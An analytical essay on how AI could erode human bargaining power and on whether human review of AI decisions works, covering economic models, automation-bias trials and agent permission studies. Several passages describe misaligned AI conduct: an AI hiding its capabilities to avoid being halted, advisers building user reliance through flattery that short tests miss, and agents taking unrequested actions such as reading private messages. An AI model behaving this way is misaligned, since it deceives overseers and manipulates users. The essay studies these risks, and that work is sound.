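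In Smith's example, the computing power needed to run an AI doctor for an hour produces $1,000 worth of medical care, while a human doctor's hour is worth $200. The same computing power could instead do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. Using it for medicine would give up $1,000 of value, so the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient. The human doctor still has work because computing power is limited and human brains don't use any of it. Smith argues that cheaper AI wouldn't change this, because a richer society would find more valuable uses for AI, which would raise the opportunity cost of using computing power for anything else.

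Comparative advantage explains who does which job, but *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* argues that it leaves open wages, the number of jobs and the distribution of the gains. If five of the human doctor's appointments in Smith's own example are worth one of the machine's, a clinic will pay her at most a fifth of what the computing power for an AI appointment costs. If that computing power costs $500, she can earn at most $100 an hour, and if it costs $50, at most $10. As *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out, no economic law ensures that there will be as many jobs as people who want them, or that the jobs will pay above any particular level.

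Smith claims only that good jobs are possible, and he describes how his argument could fail. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but they took up urban land and people's time, and both became more valuable for other purposes once cars arrived. People and AI systems both need energy and land. If AI became valuable enough, its owners could bid up the price of energy until other people couldn't afford food. Smith thinks other limits, such as the rising cost of chip factories, may restrain AI first, and that most governments would step in if those limits didn't. He now presents his argument as a case for legal limits on the land and energy that data centres use. This protection would depend on people having enough influence over the government to enforce the limits against some of the richest firms in the world.

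### Living on capital

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson objects more directly to Kulveit and colleagues' economic argument. If machines do all the work and receive no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Even if AI systems did earn wages, they are so easy to copy that competition could push their pay down to their running costs, leaving them nothing to save. If they earned more than that, governments could tax the income at over 50% and give it to people. Owners wouldn't need to understand the new economy, because AI could invest for them.

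Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, doubts that even if people owned all the capital at the start of a competitive AI economy, they would by default keep living comfortably as owners. One reason to share this doubt is that owners spend some of what their capital earns. If capital earns 10% a year and a family lives on half of that, its wealth grows by 5% a year and is more than four times as large after 30 years. But if everyone else reinvests everything and the economy grows by 10% a year, the family's share of the economy falls to about a quarter of what it was.

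Ownership also depends on a state that enforces it. Today a person who loses their savings can usually go back to work. In a fully automated economy, someone who lived on dividends could not, so they would have much more to fear from a government that stopped protecting their property. Davidson could answer that today's owners also depend on the state and that many states have protected property for centuries, but those states did so while they needed the owners' taxes and cooperation.

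Davidson accepts that only a small fraction of people own enough capital for his argument to help them. Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, explains why that fraction might become even richer relative to everyone else. In 2013 the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow without limit unless something interrupts it, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell thinks Piketty was probably wrong about the past, because capital such as hammers loses value when there aren't enough workers to use it. But Trammell thinks he was probably right about the future, because machines that could use the tools themselves would remove that constraint.

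Davidson therefore expects power to become concentrated among some people rather than everyone losing it. He guesses that everyone losing power in a world that had solved alignment is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. If he is right, some humans would stay in control, but most people would still lose their bargaining power.

### Taxes, votes and oil

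Governments could share out the gains, but they would need a new source of revenue. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, cite a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that taxes on work can raise, as a fraction of gross domestic product (GDP). If L is labour's share of income and ε measures how much taxable work shrinks in response to the tax, the maximum is

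L ÷ (1 + εL).

If ε is 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, a government could raise at most 40% of GDP when labour receives half of all income, but less than 10% when labour receives a tenth.

Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process and that companies already count for billing. A 10% rate would raise ten cents per dollar of AI use. Each country would tax the AI use of customers within its borders, wherever the data centre is, so countries without their own AI companies would get revenue too. Cloud companies would check the token counts. Nobody has yet worked out how to tax people who run models on their own machines, and countries that are home to the largest AI companies might block the tax.

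Even a tax that worked perfectly would replace people's income but not their bargaining power. Irwin and colleagues expect governments funded by AI revenue to lose their incentive to look after citizens, and want them to pass the tax before that happens. A majority could vote for it, but it would take effect only if officials, courts and police enforced it, including against the companies that supplied the machines they use.

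The closest existing cases are rentier states, which are funded largely by income from oil or other resources. Two of them, Saudi Arabia and Oman, are wealthy and provide their citizens with public jobs and subsidised services. Irwin and colleagues are therefore wrong to cite them as rentier states where most citizens live in abject poverty. The two countries are better examples of places where people live comfortably with little say in how they are governed.

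Political scientists disagree about how much oil wealth weakens democracy. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross studied 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil wealth was associated with less democratic government. He suggested that oil money lets rulers keep taxes low, buy support and pay for repression. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this "resource curse" in 2011. They tracked individual countries over long periods, some back to the nineteenth century, and found no general tendency for oil and minerals to produce dictatorship. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that the effect appeared only from the 1970s, when governments took over oil income that foreign companies had kept.

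Evidence from individual countries is also mixed. Norway was a democracy before it found oil in 1969 and remains one, though it still taxes its citizens heavily. Kuwait had one of the most assertive parliaments in the Gulf for decades despite its oil, but in May 2024 the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution. These cases suggest that revenue that does not come from citizens weakens their influence over a government but does not always end it. They also suggest that institutions are more likely to survive if they are strong before the money arrives, which is mildly encouraging for established democracies. However, every oil state still needs people to staff its ministries and police its streets, so none of them can show what would happen in a state that no longer needed people for this work.

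### Legal rights for machines

The proposals so far would restrain or tax AI. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that the law should instead give advanced AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, because trade would give them a reason not to attack people.

The argument starts with a simple game in which people and AI systems either attack or leave each other alone. If neither attacks, each side gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing, and if both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack, although both would prefer peace. A treaty would not solve this, since no court would survive to punish whoever broke it. But courts can enforce small bargains, such as a vaccine in return for computing power. If every exchange is worth 3 to each side,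 after 1,667 exchanges each has gained more than it could have gained by attacking.

Salib and Goldstein leave out impatience, saying that including it would generally just require more exchanges. With their own figures, that is true only if the parties are extremely patient. If each exchange counts for 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series adds up to only 3,000, and attacking yields more. This shows that the result depends heavily on how much both sides value the distant future, but because the figures are schematic, it doesn't show that trade would fail to keep the peace.

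People must also have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein concede that their proposal fails once human labour is worth nothing to AI systems, because trade in resources lasts only until the systems have bought what they want. Like Smith, they think the outcome depends on what limits AI. A system short of chips might hire people to maintain its servers and pay them in energy or medicines. A system short of energy would do the work itself and have a reason to let people starve.

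A later paper, *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), proposes companies that AI systems would run but identifiable humans would have to own. The companies could hold property and make contracts. Their owners would have a claim on the profits, but people who own nothing would again have none.

Peace could also leave people with very little. Salib and Goldstein consider a war between people and AI systems that would destroy 20% of all resources, with each side equally likely to win. Each side could expect 40% from fighting, so a peaceful deal would leave another 20% for them to divide. If the AI systems had a 99% chance of winning, people could expect less than 1% from fighting, and a deal might give them little more. Neither side would have a reason to break that peace, even if it left people far poorer than they were before AI existed.

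### A model of leverage

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) examines that gap between a deal people would accept and a deal that leaves them as well off as before. In its model, people and AI divide a fixed stock of resources, such as land and energy, with a share x going to people and the rest to the AI. The AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its productivity that it would keep without human help, from 0 if it can do nothing alone to 1 if it doesn't need people. The loss people can impose, γ, is the fraction of its potential output that the AI would forgo if bargaining failed. Alignment, α, is the weight the AI gives to human well-being, from 0 for none to 1 for complete.

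In the model, human well-being is 1 − e^(−sx), where x is the share of resources people hold and s is how productive those resources are. Before AI, people held all resources and s was 1. To be equally well off afterwards, they need a share of 1/s, which keeps sx at 1. If AI makes resources ten times as productive, they need a tenth of them.

An AI that doesn't care about people will pay them only what their help is worth. Without them, it would have all the resources but produce only a fraction θ of its potential. If it gives them a share x and they cooperate, it produces 1 − x of its potential. It gains from the deal only if

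1 − x > θ, or equivalently x < 1 − θ.

People need more than a tenth of the resources to end up better off than before, so a suitable deal exists only if θ is below 0.9. If θ is 0.95, the AI will give up at most 5%, half of what people need. The 0.9 limit assumes that keeping human workers and their institutions going takes less than a tenth of the resources. If it took a fifth, the limit would be 0.8.

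In the model, people must add more to production than they need to live as well as before, and a contribution of 5% would not be enough. Smith's argument from comparative advantage may be right that people will always add something, which means that θ stays below 1, but it does not show that they will add enough.

People may not get a suitable deal even when one exists. Suppose sustaining human work takes only 3% of the resources, and people would lose 80% of their former well-being if bargaining broke down. An AI with all the bargaining power would offer 3%, and people would accept, even though they would keep only about 41% of their former well-being. Competition between AI systems for human help would raise the offer, but never above 1 − θ.

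If the AI becomes fully independent, people have nothing useful to withhold and can protect themselves only by threatening damage. To get a deal that keeps them above their old level, they must then be able to destroy more than a tenth of the AI's potential output (γ > 0.1). Leverage from withholding and leverage from threats add together, so at θ = 0.95 the ability to destroy 7% would be enough, because 0.05 + 0.07 is more than 0.1. But a threat weakens as the AI's potential output grows. If that output rises tenfold while the damage people can do stays the same, γ also falls tenfold, for example from 0.2 to 0.02.

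Mohseni also shows that people have leverage only if the AI can't replace them with others. If several identical groups can supply what it needs, they undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. A union of all the suppliers could prevent this, as could a small group that controlled the supply of chips. Workers competing for the same jobs could not prevent it, even if the AI depended heavily on their labour.

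### Steps that are proved and steps that are assumed

Mohseni proves the conditions on θ and γ from his definitions, but he does not prove that AI will ever reach the point where those conditions fail. He assumes that as AI becomes more capable, it will need people less, bargain harder and lose relatively less from conflict, while people will have more to lose. These assumptions are plausible if machines can eventually do all human work, including building and repairing machines. If new tasks for people keep appearing, θ might never get high enough for the conditions to fail.

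Once people have no leverage, only alignment can keep them above their old level. With a tenth of the resources as the target, α must be at least

0.1κ ÷ (0.1κ + 0.63),

where κ is how much the AI can achieve with all the resources. That is about 0.61 if κ is 10, 0.94 if it is 100 and 0.99 if it is 1,000. The exact numbers depend on the units in which Mohseni measures the two sides' gains, but the trend towards perfect alignment does not. It does depend on a further assumption, that the AI's goals are insatiable, so that extra resources become ever more valuable to it relative to what people gain from them. Mohseni tested 16,384 combinations of values. When the worth of the AI's goal grew with its capability, about 42% of them required an α of 0.9 or more. When it did not grow, none did.

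Mohseni accepts that a system that had no use for people or their resources might leave them alone. People would then keep what they had before, but could no longer insist on keeping it. The danger comes from systems that compete with people for land and energy, because they could make people poorer without violence, by outbidding them.

Alignment could also weaken over time. An AI that leaves a tenth of its resources to people grows more slowly than one that keeps everything, so the second kind spreads unless somebody penalises it. If monitors catch a quarter of the systems that keep everything and take 30% of their resources, the expected penalty is 7.5%, which is less than the 10% those systems gain by not sharing. This assumes that systems spread according to the resources they keep, whereas today companies choose which models to copy. Customers can also leave a model that serves them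 badly, which Mohseni counts as a penalty.

People may be able to stop the development of more independent AI only while it still depends on them. They might then halt a project that could have benefited both them and the AI, because the AI would later be strong enough to break any promise it had made. Mohseni concludes that people should secure binding commitments early. He also warns against a rule that halts AI whenever it becomes highly capable, since this would give even an aligned system a reason to hide what it can do.

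### If the other party is the owners

If AI remains a tool with no goals of its own, the people who control it become the other party in the model, and α measures how much they care about everyone else. One can read θ as how far the owners could do without everyone else's work, and γ as how much others could harm the owners through strikes, taxes or closing data centres. The arithmetic stays the same, so owners who could do without nine-tenths of what other people contribute would have no selfish reason to pay them enough to live as well as before.

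Some of the assumptions look weaker in this case. Human wants can often be satisfied, and an owner with more wealth than anyone could spend might support millions of people at little personal cost. Owners also have relatives, neighbours and reputations to consider. But a company or state competing with rivals can always use more resources, even if its leader has everything a person could want. Davidson expects the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies to be able to coordinate, which would protect them from one another but would protect everyone else only if these leaders wanted it to.

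Law could restrain owners more reliably than their kindness could, because a legislature with the power to tax a company or break it up can do so whether or not the owners care about anyone. But as Mohseni points out, whoever enforces the law must either still depend on people or care about them. A country could automate its factories and keep much of its popular control, provided that its police and army still answered to the public. If machines that obeyed only a president or a supplier replaced the police and army too, the public would lose its means of enforcing the law.

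### What American pay shows

The most common evidence that people are already losing bargaining power is the fall in labour's share of income. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) reports that labour's share in American businesses outside farming fell from a peak of 66.2% in late 1960 to 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) reports that it fell to 52.8% in the next quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947, while corporate profits rose by 9%.

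A broader measure shows a similar low. On 3 December, Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) reported that workers' share of GDP had dropped below half for the first time since 1929. The 52.8% figure covers only businesses outside farming, so the gap between the two does not show how fast labour's share is falling.

AI can explain only a small part of the long decline, because most of it happened before modern AI existed. The business share was 63.9% in early 2000 and has mostly stayed between 54% and 57% since 2010. The recent lows may partly reflect AI, but they could also come from high profits in a few industries or from weaker unions. Workers can also do badly even when they are indispensable. Irwin and colleagues note that British real wages stagnated between about 1790 and 1830 while output per worker rose quickly, a period economic historians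 call Engels' pause.

More importantly, pay is a poor measure of dependence. If every American worker stayed home tomorrow, the economy would lose far more than half of its output, so θ is still low. The share could also stay high while dependence fell. Salib and Goldstein describe how, when machines make most goods very cheap, the services that still need people can take up a growing part of total spending, as happened when farming and manufacturing became more efficient.

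Mohseni recommends tracking how much of the labour, chips and power that AI systems need still comes from people. Another test is whether a strike would stop the work. Dockworkers still have leverage if the cranes stop when they walk out, even if they receive only a small share of the port's income. If the cranes keep running, their employer can choose to stop paying them, however generous their wages are now.

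## Whether a human reviewer changes a machine's decision

Organisations that automate a job often keep a person to approve the machine's decisions. This reviewer has a little influence, but protects nobody by approving everything. To improve outcomes, the reviewer has to reject some of the machine's wrong decisions and accept nearly all of its right ones.

Suppose an officer in a benefits agency reviews a system's proposals to stop people's payments. If she sees nothing but the system's risk score, she can only agree or guess, so she needs independent information, such as the claimant's payslips. She needs time to read them and the skill to recognise a mistake, which people can lose once a machine does the work. She also needs the authority to refuse, and her managers must not penalise her for using it. Overruling the system is riskier for her than following it, because she can't blame the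 system if she turns out to be wrong.

Polish job centres lacked several of these conditions. From 2014 a computer sorted unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. Researchers who studied the scheme suggested that clerks lacked time, feared repercussions from supervisors and assumed that the computer was objective. Good clerks would also rarely overrule a system that was nearly always right, so the low rate alone doesn't prove that the review was poor. To judge reviewers, researchers need to know which decisions were wrong, and they can arrange this in experiments.

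### Following bad advice and refusing good advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two forms of it, acting on wrong advice despite contrary evidence and failing to act because the machine raised no alarm. People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice.

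Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone measured the combined effect of these mistakes in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024). They pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever of the two was better alone. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer.

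Whether combining people with AI improved results depended mainly on which was better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations, but it fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. In one set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks, people scored 55% at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. At classifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI. If so, human review works worst on tasks the AI does better than people, which are the tasks institutions have most reason to automate.

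Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to search the literature on generative AI and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. On average, people working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but again did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few studies had tested the AI by itself. Results varied widely between studies, so neither average predicts what would happen in a particular hospital or office.

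Medicine has the most detailed evidence on how people respond to wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors in the trial had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while the others scored 84.9%. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

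The comparison group had good advice rather than none, so part of the gap may reflect help that the other doctors missed. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulation with 223 health professionals that addresses this problem. Correct advice helped participants greatly, and incorrect advice made them much less accurate than they were unaided. The review also reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to check.

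Experienced reviewers catch more of a machine's mistakes than novices do, but they still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82% to 46%. The researchers invented the suggestions and chose how many would be wrong, so the experiment shows how much wrong advice can mislead experts, but not how often it does so in a clinic.

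Evidence from real hospitals is thinner and more mixed. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports that junior doctors at NYU Langone Health in New York changed a smaller share of AI-written discharge summaries than of physician-written ones, although senior doctors found more errors in the AI drafts. But *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no sign in a real-world trial that doctors copied the AI's assessments. A classifier could barely tell the notes of doctors who had received AI help from those of doctors who had not. That counts against automatic copying, though it could also mean that the AI's assessments had little effect on the notes.

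Doctors can also fail to use good advice. In a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. Doctors therefore need to be able to distinguish good advice from bad, and telling them to trust machines less would not solve the problem.

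### Officials who oversee algorithms

Public officials don't always defer to computers. In three Dutch experiments published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc gave participants a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. Neither members of the public nor 1,345 civil servants followed the algorithm more than the expert. In one experiment, members of the public were more likely to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants were not, but they took part soon after a national scandal over an algorithm used in childcare benefits, which may have made them more careful.

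A human reviewer may also fail to notice that a system is unfair. In 2025 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reported an experiment with 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany who made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. The professionals were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. This is unsurprising, because discrimination is rarely visible in a single job or loan application.

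Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for people to oversee algorithms in government. He concluded from research on how people use algorithms that people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies require, and he argues that unreliable review can be worse than useless. Suppose a court wants to buy software that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, and critics object that the scores are inaccurate. The court can answer that a judge will make the final decision. This answer may get the software approved even if judges seldom notice its mistakes. If a bad score harms a defendant, the supplier and the court's managers can then blame the judge.

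Green does not conclude that algorithms should decide alone. He wants an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision at all, and to show evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed. He also wants the public to be able to review and approve the case before the agency uses the system. This moves human judgement from individual decisions to the choice of system, where people can look at error rates and patterns. A weakness of the proposal is that an agency that wants the software would write the justification, and few members of the public could check it. But the need to produce evidence would at least require the agency to test its reviewers.

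His criticism applies most strongly when people accept a doubtful system because a human reviews its decisions. If a system is good enough to use without human approval, a reviewer who adds little mainly wastes money.

### Approving what agents do

Millions of people now review the actions of AI agents, which often ask their users for permission before running a command or sending a file. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that these users want to finish their own task but must also judge whether each step is safe. Every refusal delays the task. People who face many such requests tend to stop reading them, which researchers call approval fatigue.

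*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the agent acted without an approval prompt, often because users had switched prompts off rather than answer hundreds in a session. In 31 cases the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a script can look routine even when the script contains dangerous instructions.

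The largest test comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the result. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks with an agent. Partway through each session, the study replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused the command 13.6% of the time overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

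People stopped only six commands that the checker let through. Requiring approval from both a person and the checker would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not protecting their own files. The comparison also covered only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often people or the checker would have stopped harmless ones. In August 2026 Anthropic began making the checker the default for new sessions on most of its plans, which moves users from approving commands (in the loop) to monitoring them and stepping in when needed (on the loop).

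The same company's data suggest that people review more carefully when the question is worth their attention. Users approve 97% of requests for single actions but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting. Plans are also easier to judge, because users know what they want done even if they can't read a command.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared setting rules in advance, which might avoid the fatigue, with approving or blocking actions one at a time. In the study, 113 people who did not work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of the seven and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required. The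 blocking rate for unrequested actions was about 20 percentage points lower among people who first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

The rules failed because participants avoided committing themselves. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each category, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent then asked, they approved two-thirds of the actions they had not requested. They felt about equally in control under every arrangement, so a reviewer's sense of control is a poor guide to how much control they have.

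An agent that learns from past approvals could make this worse. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving. A system that treated such approval as growing trust would ask less often just when its user had stopped paying attention. Some experienced users seem to change how they supervise rather than stop supervising. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that they let more actions through automatically but also interrupt agents more often.

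### When review adds errors

Review can make decisions worse even if reviewers catch many mistakes. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions about benefits and gets 200 of them wrong. Reviewers check all 10,000, correct 30% of the errors and wrongly reverse 1% of the correct decisions. They fix 60 errors but add 98, so the agency ends up with 238 errors instead of 200.

In general, if the machine's error rate is *e*, reviewers correct a share *c* of the errors and wrongly reverse a share *w* of the correct decisions, review reduces errors only if

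*c* × *e* > *w* × (1 − *e*).

In the example, *w* must be below 60 ÷ 9,800, or about 0.6%. Correct decisions outnumber errors by 49 to 1, so reviewers must be more than 49 times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a right one. If engineers improved the system to 20 errors in 10,000 decisions, the same reviewers would have to keep wrongful reversals below about 0.06%, so review that had reduced errors could start to add them.

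Checking fewer decisions can help if the agency chooses them well. Suppose the system can flag its 1,000 least certain decisions, and these contain 120 of the 200 errors. The table compares several arrangements.

| What people review | Errors corrected | Correct decisions reversed | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| All 10,000 decisions | 60 | 98 | 238 |
| 1,000 chosen at random | 6 | 10 | 204 |
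| The 1,000 least certain | 36 | 9 | 173 |
| The 1,000 least certain, with time to catch 60% of errors | 72 | 9 | 137 |

Reviewers could wrongly reverse up to about 4% of the uncertain decisions and still break even. They would also have ten times as long for each case, so the last row assumes that they catch more errors. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes the same point about agents, arguing that a person can carefully read five requests a day but, given five hundred, will just be clicking "Approve" by the three-hundredth.

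This depends on the machine being uncertain when it is wrong. Yan also tested a language model that sorted software tools into categories so that a user's rules could block them. The model's mistakes let through 14% of the tools that a rule should have blocked. Sending its least confident answers to a person reduced that figure only to 11%, because the model was confident about most of its mistakes. In the benefits example, at least 80 errors would never reach a reviewer. Random checks would remove few of them, but would show the agency that such errors exist.

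Choosing cases by their stakes does not necessarily select the ones the machine gets wrong. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 decisions would stop a family's whole income, and 10 of these are errors. The original reviewers would correct three of the errors but wrongly reverse about five correct decisions, adding about two errors overall. Review would still be worthwhile if stopping an income by mistake did much more harm than continuing to pay one by mistake. It would also reduce errors if the extra time let reviewers correct eight of the ten without reversing more correct decisions.

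### Designs that make review better

Some of the conditions for good review can be built into the process. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) examines requests that look harmless in isolation. For example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file and then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only the last step has no reason to refuse.

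Eighty volunteers made 960 decisions about such requests, half of which were unsafe. With an ordinary prompt, they approved 55% of the unsafe requests. With a display that quoted the user's original instruction and stated what the action would do in light of the earlier steps, they approved 24%. Approval of legitimate requests fell from 92% to 86%, and the typical decision took 33 seconds instead of 16. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. A plain log with the same facts reduced unsafe approvals to 32.5%, and the further drop to 24% when the facts were organised could be due to chance.

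At the error rate in the benefits example, the better display would reduce unsafe approvals from 110 to about 48 in 10,000 requests but raise wrongful refusals from about 817 to 1,388. This would be worthwhile only if an unsafe approval did more than about nine times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. A leaked file may well be that much worse, since the agent can usually repeat a harmless request that was refused. The volunteers would probably also have refused fewer requests if only one in fifty had been unsafe, although they might then have paid less attention.

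Doctors improve when they have a reason to compare their own judgement with the machine's. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American doctors a system that analysed each case alongside them and then set out where its analysis and theirs agreed and disagreed. Doctors scored 75% with ordinary resources, 82% when they gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, and 85% when the AI went first. The AI alone scored slightly higher than either group, though the difference could be due to chance. The 2024 trial, in which access to a language model made almost no difference, used the same written cases, which suggests that the new process helped.

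Unexpectedly, the order affected the AI's answers. When the doctor went first, the AI could see the doctor's answers, and its own list included all of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases. When the AI went first, that happened in 3%. A machine that has seen the first opinion may mostly repeat it, so designers need to protect the machine's independence as well as the person's.

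Another trial gave doctors a warning from outside the system they were checking. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors considered six cases with ChatGPT's advice, which contained serious planted errors in three. Half the doctors also saw a figure for ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three different AI models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because they saw both the figure and the traffic light, the trial can't show how much each one helped. The warning also came from machines, so it would fail if all three models shared ChatGPT's mistake.

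Dividing the work between a person and an AI may be better than having the person repeat what the AI did. In their 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although the studies differed in other ways too. In the benefits agency, the system could compare records while an officer phoned claimants to ask about facts missing from the records. The officer would then add information the system lacks instead of reviewing the same evidence.

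None of these trials tested whether reviewers are afraid to overrule the machine. The participants had no supervisor to displease and no backlog to clear. An agency could test this by planting known errors among real cases, as Anthropic did with its testers, and measuring how many errors its officers catch and how many correct decisions they reverse. It could then check whether officers with heavier workloads or stricter managers overrule the machine less often.

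### Advice that nobody reviews

Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave a partner is the only reviewer of its answer, with no formal sign-off and no colleague to check it. They may have asked because they did not trust their own judgement.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harm of this kind in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They used AI models to classify the conversations so that researchers did not have to read them. The study defines a person as disempowered in a situation if their beliefs about it are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Claude could create this risk by confirming a false belief, judging right and wrong on the user's behalf, or taking over a personal decision or message. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself,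 because a driver who can no longer navigate by the stars can still get where they want to go with satellite navigation.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, and the other two kinds were rarer. At that 0.076% rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe risk was much more common where decisions were personal. It appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, but in under 1% of those about software.

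Most of these figures count risks rather than harm. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had adopted a distorted belief and acted on it in 0.048% of conversations, and that they had acted against their values in 0.018%. Some had sent a partner or relative a message Claude wrote and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true rates may be higher, since people who regret a decision don't always return to tell the chatbot, and those with a false belief may never discover it. Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed case of distorted value judgements, but such cases would be especially hard to see in a single conversation.

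Users gave conversations with a moderate or severe risk a higher share of positive ratings than average. The share of rated conversations that carried such a risk also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether the models, the users or the kind of people who leave ratings had changed. The study covers one company's product, and an Anthropic model classified the conversations, though its severity ratings were within one level of human judges' ratings more than 95% of the time. The study offers little support for the idea that chatbots already run many people's lives, but it shows that user satisfaction is a poor safeguard, because people may approve of advice that weakens their own judgement.

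Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models how an adviser could gain influence from such approval. Let *ε* be the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. After each exchange it becomes

new *ε* = (1 − δ) × *ε* + η × (1 − *ε*),

where δ is how quickly reliance fades and η is how much the latest message builds it. A plainly helpful answer has an η of zero. A flattering message, or one that encourages dependence, has a higher η but is slightly less useful, so the user likes it less at the time. The model assumes that people who rely on an adviser more also rate its answers more highly. An adviser rewarded for approval can therefore accept a worse rating now in exchange for better ones later.

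The adviser gains from building reliance only if the relationship lasts long enough. In Oberman's example, one message that builds reliance lowers approval by 0.1 units and raises *ε* from 0 to 0.01, which adds 0.01 units to every later round. Reliance doesn't fade, and each round counts for 5% less than the one before. Over a session of 15 rounds, the discounted gains add up to about 0.097 units, so the best policy is to give plain answers throughout. Over 16 rounds they add up to about 0.102, so the best policy is to build reliance at the start. The adviser's goal is the same in both cases, so a test that used only short sessions would miss the behaviour.

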